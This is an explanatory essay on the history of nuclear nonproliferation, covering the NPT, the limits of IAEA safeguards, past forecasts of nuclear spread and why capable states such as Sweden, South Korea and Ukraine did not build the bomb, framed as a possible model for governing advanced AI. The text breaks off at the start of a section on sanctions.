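# What Nuclear Nonproliferation Shows About Restraining Dangerous Actors Without Mass Surveillance

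## What a nuclear weapon needs, and the rules against its spread

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear weapons. Since the late 1960s it has relied on a treaty, international inspectors, trade controls and the pressure that great powers put on their allies and rivals. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly count for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that there were about 12,187 warheads in the world in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian.

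Nine nuclear powers is fewer than most people expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 to 25, and dozens of states now have the money, scientists and technical ability to build a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a research review by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Carl Robichaud (2023) points out in the magazine *Asterisk* that jet engines, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade as the bomb and spread worldwide. Governments kept the number of nuclear powers down without mass surveillance, meaning the routine monitoring of a whole population. Inspectors tracked uranium and plutonium, and intelligence agencies followed particular sites and suspects.

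Some people who worry about dangerous AI fear that only mass surveillance could restrain it, but the nuclear record may be a counterexample. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear activities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines each of the nuclear inspection systems for lessons that drafters of an AI treaty could use.

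### Fissile material

Every nuclear weapon needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. In practice, that means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, which policy writers call fissile material. Neither can be mined, so a state that wants a bomb has to make one of them or get it from someone else.

One route is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the reaction. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less. The IAEA treats uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as directly usable in a weapon, though some specialists think that threshold is too lenient. Weapon designers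 usually want more than 90 percent.

The other route uses a reactor. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, until a chemical plant separates it out in a process called reprocessing.

Both routes require industrial plants, and the world has few of them. Friederike Frieß and colleagues, in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, list 23 significant enrichment plants in 14 states, and reprocessing plants in ten states, one of which, Britain, has closed its own. Building a plant can take decades. Japan broke ground on its Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 1993 and now plans to start it in 2027. But a plant for weapons can be much smaller than a commercial one. Pakistan's military enrichment plant at Kahuta has less than one percent of the capacity of the civilian plant at Almelo in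 the Netherlands. Even a small plant is a building full of specialized equipment that somebody had to buy or make, and several governments have tried to hide one.

Knowledge of how to design a bomb has been much harder to contain. It escaped secrecy early, in Robichaud's account, and states of modest means such as Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all managed to use it. Baker calls acquiring weapon-usable material the hardest step and describes design and assembly as "relatively simple" by comparison, though these programs still needed skilled people and years of work. Governments therefore tried to control the material, a metal that Baker notes is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. If the scarce ingredient had been an idea, they would have had to watch the people who might have it.

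The materials and processes used to make nuclear weapons also produce electricity and medical isotopes, according to a primer by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make uranium for bombs. By the 1960s many governments wanted reactors, and the United States had spent a decade sharing civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace program. Few governments would have accepted a plain ban on the technology.

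### The treaty

Governments agreed to an exchange in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty has eleven articles. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), gives the full text.

The treaty divides its members into two classes. A "nuclear-weapon State" is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons, but under Article I they must not give them to anyone or help a state without them build its own. Every other member promises under Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". Because of the second phrase, a member can't exempt a device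 by calling it peaceful, as India, which had never joined the treaty, did when it tested its first device in 1974.

In return, the members without weapons keep what Article IV calls their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the others agree to share equipment and information. The text does not name enrichment or reprocessing, so a member may build plants for both, as long as they are for peaceful use and under inspection.

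Under Article III, each member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Safeguards cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty under the treaty, but all members must refuse to export nuclear material, or equipment designed specially for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved comes under safeguards. The preamble describes the aim as safeguarding the flow of material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". Those points are places such as pipes, storerooms and loading bays, and the treaty does not require states to monitor their citizens.

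In exchange, Article VI obliges the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith toward an end to the arms race and toward disarmament, but it sets no deadline. States without nuclear weapons have complained about this ever since, and recent figures support their complaint. The world total is falling because states are still dismantling retired warheads, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for use rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

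Finally, Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

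The IAEA helps states use nuclear technology and checks that they use it peacefully. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors test the declaration by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and installing seals and cameras. If the figures do not add up, the agency can ask the state to explain, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, can find the state in breach of its obligations.

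The IAEA has far less power than a police force. Robichaud stresses that it cannot impose conditions that a state has not accepted. The stricter inspection rules it drew up in the 1990s apply only in the states that volunteered for them, about 140 when Robichaud wrote. The agency has no spies, so to find nuclear sites that a state has not reported, it relies on its own limited analysis and on tips that national intelligence agencies provide voluntarily, informally and inconsistently, according to Baker. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that the IAEA also has no legal authority over how a state guards its material against theft. Each government is responsible for that, and the agency helps when asked.

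Above all, the IAEA cannot punish anyone. It can report a breach to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions, but the five states with a veto there are the same five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. When those five disagree about a case, it can stall.

North Korea showed the limits of these rules. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the treaty. It owed three months' notice but maintained that it had already given this in 1993, during an earlier withdrawal it suspended at the last moment. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the IAEA's board responded on 12 February with a resolution finding North Korea in "further non-compliance". The board told the Security Council and the General Assembly that the agency could no longer verify what was happening to the country's nuclear material. The board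 had no other tools, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

CSIS observes that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true of finished weapons, but it slightly overstates how well the system works. Inspectors discovered in the 1990s that North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member of the treaty. A state can make some progress toward a weapon as a member and then withdraw.

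Iran is discussing the same exit. The IAEA voted on 9 September 2026 for a resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council over breaches of its nonproliferation obligations, and Iran dismissed the resolution as a political tool. Diao and Shadati (2026) reported in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's membership in the treaty. Eleven days later, *Fars* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta, reported that Iran's parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law as soon as the country's leadership decided on one.

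A treaty that cannot enforce itself may still help governments that can enforce it. CSIS argues that other governments learn from inspections when and where to apply sanctions or threats, and that a state has a reason not to start a weapons program if it expects inspectors to catch it. The use of inspections to guide pressure is well documented, but deterrence is much harder to show because a program that was never started leaves no evidence.

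### The nine states

The warhead figures in the table are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 and include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Israel has never acknowledged a test or confirmed that it has nuclear weapons; the date listed for Israel is the one Robichaud gives for its first weapon.

| State | First test | Warheads | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | Member, may keep weapons |
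| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | 5,420 | Member, may keep weapons |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | Member, may keep weapons |
| France | 1960 | 370 | Member, may keep weapons; joined after the Cold War |
| China | 1964 | 620 | Member, may keep weapons; joined after the Cold War |
| Israel | None confirmed; first weapon presumed 1967 | 90 | Never joined |
| India | 1974 | 190 | Never joined |
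| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | Joined 1985, announced withdrawal 2003 |

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not break it. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, and as of 2011 the remaining members had issued no statement on it. Baker counts all but ten of the world's states as bound by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons.

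Four other countries once had nuclear weapons on their territory. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons they were left with when the Soviet Union broke apart.

### Latency, supply and demand

Some states outside the table have no nuclear weapons but could build one fairly quickly, an ability called nuclear latency. Robichaud counts about two dozen states that keep some latency as a hedge. The degree varies, and the list of enrichment plants gives a rough idea of the range. It includes six states without nuclear weapons: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch and German plants are among the larger ones in the world, while Argentina's may not be producing anything.

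Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, with 8.6 tonnes of it in Japan and the rest in France and Britain, but it has no nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 60 warheads, though it has only roughly 0.04 tonnes of separated plutonium and an unknown amount of highly enriched uranium.

A state can reach this latency without breaking the treaty, and be what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" from a weapon. In May 2025, before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. The IAEA knew the amount because inspectors were still measuring it. By March 2026 the SIPRI tables listed the material as unsafeguarded. Even when inspectors can establish where material is, they cannot verify what a government will want to do in the future.

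Supply-side measures withhold the means to build a nuclear weapon, for instance by refusing to sell centrifuge parts or by locking up plutonium. Demand-side measures reduce a country's desire for one, and the classic example is a nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend it. Some measures do both, such as sanctions, which can deprive a program of equipment and make the government question whether the program is worth continuing.

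Supply-side measures have the most effect on states that still lack something they need to build a bomb. Even then, a sufficiently determined government may eventually succeed. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, declared that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if that was what getting a bomb required. Suppliers have little left to withhold from Japan or the Netherlands, so if those states stay unarmed, it must be mostly because of what their governments want.

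## Forecasting how far nuclear weapons would spread

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. A few minutes later he raised the possible number for the 1970s to 25. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes both remarks. Four states had nuclear weapons at the time. China and Israel brought the number to six by 1970, and India brought it to seven by 1975, less than half of Kennedy's lowest figure for that year.

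People who call nonproliferation a success often compare today's nine nuclear powers with the 25 that Kennedy warned about. The comparison is fair only if 25 was a reasonable estimate of how many there would have been without nonproliferation efforts.

### The McNamara memorandum

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) traces Kennedy's warning to a secret memorandum that Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara sent him on 12 February 1963. McNamara wrote that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He thought many others could follow soon afterwards, because the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five.

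The memorandum included a table of estimates of how many years each country would need for a first test, and then for a weapon that an aircraft or missile could carry. The last column rated each country's motivation. The table below gives McNamara's figures for the eight states he named and three others, followed by what happened.

| State | Years to a first test | Motivation | By 1973 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
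| **Named by McNamara** | | | | |
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 | Nuclear-armed |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Presumed armed from 1967 | Nuclear-armed, unacknowledged |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapons | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | No weapons; tested in 1974 | Nuclear-armed |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No weapons | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapons | No weapons |
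| Australia | Unclear | Low | No weapons | No weapons |
| South Africa | No row in the table | No row in the table | No weapons; crash program began that year | Gave up the six it built |
| **Others in the table** | | | | |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapons | No weapons |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No weapons | No weapons |
| Egypt (as the United Arab Republic) | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No weapons | No weapons |

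Two of the eight states had nuclear weapons by McNamara's date. Four eventually built them, and three have them now. Pakistan and North Korea, the only other states to have built nuclear weapons since 1963, are not in the table.

This scoring is a little harsh on McNamara, who wrote only that the eight "might" get the bomb. Most of his columns are about capability, meaning how soon a country could have a weapon if it tried. Canada could have tested sooner than any country except China, but McNamara rated Canada's motivation "very low". Among the states that had not yet tested, he rated only China, Israel and Egypt higher than "moderate", and China and Israel got the bomb. A forecast based only on his motivation ratings would have been better than Kennedy's, though it would have missed India and South Africa.

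When Kennedy spoke publicly about the spread of nuclear weapons, he didn't discuss countries' motivation to acquire them. In *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings Institution survey of six decades of nuclear forecasts, Yusuf (2009) argues that this omission made independent experts more afraid of a rapid spread.

### The secret estimates

Three months after the news conference, American intelligence agencies came to a much calmer view. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment that the agencies write for policymakers. It also lists eight countries that could afford nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within ten years. Lavoy, who had a copy with the names blacked out, presumed they were the same eight as McNamara's. The declassified text shows that the estimate, written four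 months after McNamara's list, named Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

The analysts thought a small program was cheap, estimating that one making one or two simple weapons a year would cost $140 million to $180 million up to its first explosion. But they expected politics and military needs to matter more than "differences in national wealth and technical skill". Their table measured lead times from the day a government decided to build a bomb, and they believed that only China had started a weapons program. They thought Israel would probably try within several years unless outside pressure stopped it. They correctly expected no widespread proliferation over the next ten years.

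The analysts also did well on the timing of China's first test. They judged that it would most likely come in late 1964 or afterwards, and it came on 16 October 1964. Yusuf's verdict that the intelligence estimates "completely missed" China's progress therefore seems too strong, although earlier estimates had swung back and forth on the date. The analysts did get the material wrong, since they expected a plutonium device and China used highly enriched uranium.

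The National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012) describes a new estimate that the agencies issued five days after the Chinese test. They put the chance that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years at "better than even". India eventually built them, but it took almost ten years to test a device. The analysts gave Sweden a less than even chance, thought the odds were against a Japanese bomb and considered a West German one unlikely. None of those three countries built nuclear weapons.

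They wrongly concluded that Israel's leaders had "probably" not yet decided to develop nuclear weapons. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had taken the basic decisions in 1962. One of their reasons was that Israel seemed to have no plant for separating plutonium, an obstacle it overcame with a secret facility at Dimona. By December the CIA was even more mistaken and thought Israel had probably decided against the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). The June 1963 estimate had been more accurate than either of the later ones.

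Some officials concluded that they needed to study governments more than reactors. In his November 1964 memorandum, *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow described each decision to build a bomb as a "complex politico-military calculus". He wanted the United States to find out which factors mattered most to each government and to act on those directly.

In the next estimate, in January 1966, the analysts expected only India to start a weapons program in the next several years. They named Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa as the countries most likely to want the bomb within a decade, and judged all three would need "substantial outside help". Lavoy points out that this underestimated South Africa, which built an arsenal on its own. State Department analysts had already foreseen that Pakistan would turn to China for help if India went ahead.

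India's test in May 1974 ended this period of calm. In December 1975 a CIA study named ten more countries that had both the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. The study saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation" and concluded that governments could at most "delay and space out" the arrival of new nuclear powers. Only two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build weapons, a lower proportion than McNamara's four in eight. The CIA had tried to take incentives into account, but they were hard to judge from Washington.

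### Six decades of overshooting

Forecasts from outside government were more pessimistic. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to work out which countries could make a bomb. It concluded that twelve could each produce a few plutonium weapons within five years and listed another fourteen that lacked only trained staff or money. Of the first twelve, France, China and India have built nuclear weapons; Israel was in neither group.

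The British politician Denis Healey wrote in the same year that "no country has resisted the temptation" once it was physically able to make atomic weapons. This was probably already false. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, but it had not built one. They thought the right incentives could keep other capable states from building one too. China's test changed Beaton's mind, and in 1966 he predicted that eight more states could have the bomb by 1985 and that there would be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

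Yusuf finds that experts in almost every period expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did. Independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies, though their forecasts grew closer after 1964. He attributes the early errors partly to the belief that technology drove the spread, when governments' intentions mattered more.

He also finds that forecasters usually named the right countries but got the dates wrong. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American analysts circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. India first tested years later than forecasters in 1964 had expected, and almost nobody foresaw that it would test again and declare itself a nuclear power in 1998.

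Naming the right countries is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a forecaster who lists 26 candidates will catch most of the real ones, and Yusuf counts across decades of lists. North Korea was missing from McNamara's table and from the CIA's 1975 list of ten. Yusuf's survey covers only declassified American documents and writing in English, so better forecasts may exist in other archives.

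### The idea that spread is natural

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, thinks the trouble starts with the word "proliferation". His paper *The Oracles of Proliferation* (2011) traces its use for nuclear weapons to a 1961 article by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. Biologists use the word for cells that multiply by dividing. Pelopidas argues that, applied to weapons, it suggests a disease that spreads by itself from each country to its neighbors, and leaves out that a government has to decide to build each arsenal.

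His numbers do not fit this picture well. On the broadest count he could find, 39 states had engaged in nuclear activities with a possible military purpose, about a fifth of United Nations members. Twenty-eight of them stopped, and ten got the bomb. If India is included, the number of states with nuclear weapons on their territory fell from eleven in 1991 to seven in 1996, as South Africa and three former Soviet republics gave theirs up. The chain reaction from neighbor to neighbor also has exceptions. Egypt, for example, abandoned its nuclear ambitions around 1970, just as Israel's program was becoming better known.

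Pelopidas argues that experts remember unpleasant surprises, such as a sudden test, and forget the many times a state they had worried about did nothing. This makes each new forecast too high. It also makes disarmament seem to go against the course of history, so governments feel they can only slow the spread.

The count of 39 is generous, however, because it includes states whose interest was slight or doubtful. It also includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which Pelopidas himself hesitates to call proliferators because they inherited their weapons. A stricter list would have fewer states that gave up. Some in Washington also doubted that the spread was automatic. The analysts of June 1963 gave politics more weight than technology and expected few new nuclear powers.

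### Whether anyone could have done better

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a nuclear test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen of the 47 responses came from specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the rest from well-educated generalists. Each survey covered 21 candidates, including a catch-all entry for terrorist groups. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores the forecasts as of 2022. By then India, Pakistan and North Korea had done so.

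The specialists had given an average probability of 72 percent to the events that happened over the 25 years, and the generalists had given 52 percent. For events that did not happen, the specialists averaged 9 percent and the generalists 13 percent. The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. The specialists averaged 0.05 and the generalists 0.08. A formula that gave every candidate the true average rate, which nobody could have known in advance, scored 0.10.

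The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave an event more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the generalists. Expertise gave no such advantage on a parallel set of questions about borders and secession. Both groups still overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists by about 4 percentage points and the generalists by about 6.

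These results rest on three countries and a small number of people, who spent about a minute on each candidate. They also had an easier job than McNamara, who had to guess which governments would start a weapons program. The specialists were judging which existing programs would become public. India had exploded a device in 1974, and the researchers cite Pakistan and North Korea as states with weapons programs already under way. Still, one forecaster's explanation from 1997, that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", shows how far thinking had moved since Healey.

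### Wrong forecasts or self-defeating ones

The forecasts may have been too high because most governments capable of building the bomb never much wanted it, or because the forecasts themselves frightened governments into policies that prevented the predicted spread.

Alarm about the spread of nuclear weapons influenced policy. Lavoy writes that the Kennedy administration pursued a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, proposed a shared Atlantic nuclear force to satisfy the West Germans, and considered attacking China's nuclear sites. After the Chinese test, President Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which reported that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread. Nonproliferation then became a top priority, according to Lavoy, and the spread slowed "as a result".

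But he does not show that one caused the other, and several of the causal links are weak. The United States never set up the Atlantic force and never attacked China. The test ban did take effect in 1963, but the idea was already nine years old. The title of McNamara's memorandum, "The Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons with and without a Test Ban Agreement", suggests that he was arguing for a policy already under consideration.

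The motivation column is stronger evidence, because McNamara filled it in before any of these policies could have worked. Australia, Canada and Italy already had little interest in a bomb in February 1963, so nothing prompted by Kennedy's warning can explain it, though older policies might. The June 1963 analysts expected West German interest to rise if Germans came to doubt that their allies would use nuclear weapons to defend them. If older policies do explain the low interest, the forecasters went wrong by overlooking restraints that already existed.

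American intelligence analysts gave some support to both readings in 1985. They wrote that incentives to build the bomb "have not been as strong as once thought", which means the earlier forecasts had been wrong. They added that almost every change over the previous ten years had raised the cost of a weapons program or reduced what a state could expect to gain from it.

The CIA's 1975 list counts against the self-defeating reading, at least in its simplest form. The CIA knew about the NPT, which had been in force for five years, and still named eight countries that never built a bomb. Defending that reading would require showing that measures taken after 1975 stopped those countries.

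Evidence from inside the capable states could help show why the forecast failed. If a government was preparing to build a bomb and stopped after a foreign offer or threat, and fear of wider spread had prompted that offer or threat, then the forecast helped prevent what it predicted. If the government had already lost interest before anyone pressed it, the forecast was wrong. Comparing states also helps. Britain and France built weapons despite an American promise to protect them, while many states without such a promise did not. Sweden would be a good test. McNamara estimated that it was two or three years from a bomb, its military wanted one, and it ran a secret weapons research program while public opposition grew. To support the view that the forecast helped prevent a Swedish bomb, Swedish records would have to show that American pressure, rather than Swedish voters, tipped the decision.

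## Persuading capable states not to build

Sweden had scientists, uranium and a reactor program, and by the mid-1950s its military commanders openly wanted a bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build one, and the party's women's federation firmly opposed it. Around 1960 the government put off the decision and allowed only research on protection against nuclear attack, though a good deal of that work was also useful for building weapons. Meanwhile, many officers came to prefer aircraft and other conventional arms, since a bomb would have been paid for from the same budget. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

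American officials discouraged Sweden from building a bomb and decided in 1960 not to help it do so. But the Social Democrats had already been arguing for years about whether to build one. Swedish politics seems to have mattered more than American pressure, which suggests that 1960s forecasters were simply wrong about Sweden.

Many other countries could have built a bomb and didn't. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty had the industry and expertise to build one in a crash program. Political scientists have four main explanations for their restraint.

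### Four explanations

Most officials and scholars first look to security to explain why a state builds a bomb. They think it does so when it faces a serious military threat, usually from a nuclear-armed rival, and has no other way to meet it. A weaker state can instead rely on an ally's arsenal, and the United States offers this protection to Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO. If they are right, states will stay without nuclear weapons as long as their region is calm or they trust their protector, and reconsider if either changes. Sagan objects that scholars often begin with a government's decision and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it.

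A second explanation is pressure from the protector. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that a powerful state may have to threaten to abandon an ally as well as promise to defend it. No ally can be certain that a promise will last, so even a well-protected one has a reason to want its own bomb. Miller's review of the paper, *Article Review 50* (2016), repeats its count of 27 states under American protection during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway. If Gerzhoy is right, protected states will keep seeking nuclear weapons, and those that depend most on their protector's army will give way when that protector threatens to abandon them.

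Other scholars focus on domestic politics. Nuclear laboratories, military services and politicians may all gain from a weapons program whether or not the country does. The political scientist Etel Solingen adds that governments that rely on exporters, banks and foreign investors have more to lose from a nuclear dispute than inward-looking governments do. If she is right, nuclear policy should change when a new coalition takes power, even if foreign threats stay the same.

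India is Sagan's best example of domestic politics driving a nuclear decision. It waited ten years after China's first test to explode a device, and it made no consistent effort to get a foreign security guarantee in the meantime. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on the 1974 test with a few advisers and scientists. The defense minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. Gandhi's government was deeply unpopular at the time, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan accepts that this doesn't prove her motive, which she never explained to the scientists.

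The last explanation is about what the bomb symbolizes. Sagan compares weapons to national airlines, which poor countries have founded because a modern state was supposed to have one. France authorized secret weapons research in December 1954 and money for a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, the humiliation writers often cite as the reason for the French bomb. West Germany, Italy and several other capable European states faced the same Soviet threat and did not build a bomb. Sagan thinks French leaders wanted one mainly to prove that France was still a great power.

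If states want the bomb partly for prestige, the NPT could reduce demand by making it disreputable for new states to build one. Jacques Hymans puts more weight on individual leaders. He expects the push for a bomb to come from "oppositional nationalists", who deeply fear a foreign enemy and are intensely proud of their nation's ability to face it. Few leaders fit that description, which would explain why few states have tried to build a bomb.

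### Allies who wanted a bomb anyway

West Germany's case suggests that reassurance alone may not be enough. The country had hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, a treaty guarantee, and physical access to American nuclear weapons under a NATO plan, but it was on McNamara's list of possible nuclear powers. In 1954 it promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but a few years later it secretly discussed developing them jointly with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks in 1958.

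Gerzhoy concludes that American threats of abandonment, together with assurances, made West Germany back down. Miller finds the evidence convincing but is unsure how much assurance an ally needs. West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Johnson dropped the plan for a shared Atlantic nuclear force, even though American troops stayed. Domestic politics also affected when West Germany signed the NPT. The previous government had been unable to agree on the treaty, but Willy Brandt's new government signed it in November 1969, about five weeks after taking office.

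South Korea began its program in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee wanted protection in case the rest left too. His country had few nuclear facilities, so he arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that he was risking the whole relationship, including loans and support for civilian nuclear power, and Seoul canceled the purchase in January 1976. South Korean officials hinted at reviving the program when President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw American ground troops, a plan he later shelved.

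Taiwan started work on nuclear weapons after China's 1964 test and had a research reactor from Canada that could produce plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan promised to give up reprocessing but quietly continued some of the work. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected to the United States with evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor.

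The security explanation accounts well for why both governments wanted a bomb but poorly for why they stopped. The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, which should have made a Taiwanese bomb more likely. But Taiwan still needed American arms and reactor fuel, and it gave in again eight years later.

Like the United States, the Soviet Union restrained its allies. Robichaud notes in Asterisk that it suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact.

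### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both ran nuclear programs from the 1970s that could eventually have produced weapons, and both avoided full membership in Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil's military had a secret enrichment project. It is less clear that either wanted an arsenal. Hymans argues that Argentina's leaders wanted technological independence and never sought a bomb.

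Argentina and Brazil announced in 1990 that they would give up their programs. They had not fought each other since 1828, which scholars who favor the security explanation point out, but this had been just as true when the programs began. Argentina had also lost the 1982 Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power, which should have made it want a bomb more.

Elected civilians had replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, with support from banks and exporters who wanted access to world markets. The nuclear programs mostly benefited the armed forces and the atomic bureaucracy, so the new governments had little reason to keep paying for them. This is the best case for Solingen's argument, and Sagan accepts the account. The lack of a dangerous neighbor probably made it easier to give up the programs, even if it didn't prompt the decision.

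### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa went further and built six weapons. President F.W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed them because of Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola from 1975. The government planned to reveal the arsenal in a crisis, and perhaps test a weapon over the ocean, to shock the United States into coming to South Africa's aid.

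The dates do not fit this story very well. The minister of mines authorized research on nuclear explosives in 1971. Prime Minister John Vorster approved the building of several devices and a test site in 1974, before the Cubans came. Nobody had consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. Sagan believes the project started as a plan to use explosions in mining and acquired a military purpose later.

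De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling South Africa's nuclear weapons as soon as he became president in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government took the weapons apart and burned the program's records before telling the world they had existed. Sagan thinks this suggests the government feared leaving a bomb to a future government led by the African National Congress, or to white extremists. That seems plausible, but a ceasefire in Angola and the 1988 agreement on Namibia's independence had already made the country safer, so the security explanation is stronger here than Sagan allows.

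Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Moscow kept the launch codes for the long-range missiles, so Ukraine could not launch them, though its missile industry might eventually have found a way to take control. Support for keeping the weapons rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. Several prominent scholars thought keeping them was Ukraine's only rational protection against Russia.

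In July 1990 Ukraine's parliament voted 355 to 4 for a declaration of sovereignty that renounced nuclear weapons, largely to separate the country from Moscow. Politicians who later wanted to keep the arsenal had to explain why Ukraine should break its word and join a group that included North Korea and Iraq. The United States and its allies offered money for dismantling and warned of economic harm if Ukraine refused. In 1994 Ukraine joined the NPT, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

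Sagan treats Ukraine as strong evidence for norms, but the country was also nearly bankrupt and did not control the weapons it was giving up. The norm probably helped mainly by making the money and the threats easier to organize and accept. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by launching a full invasion in 2022, which showed other governments that a written assurance may not protect them.

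### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Nicholas Miller, the political scientist who reviewed Gerzhoy's paper, found that American sanctions against weapons programs already under way succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases, but he thinks this record is misleading.

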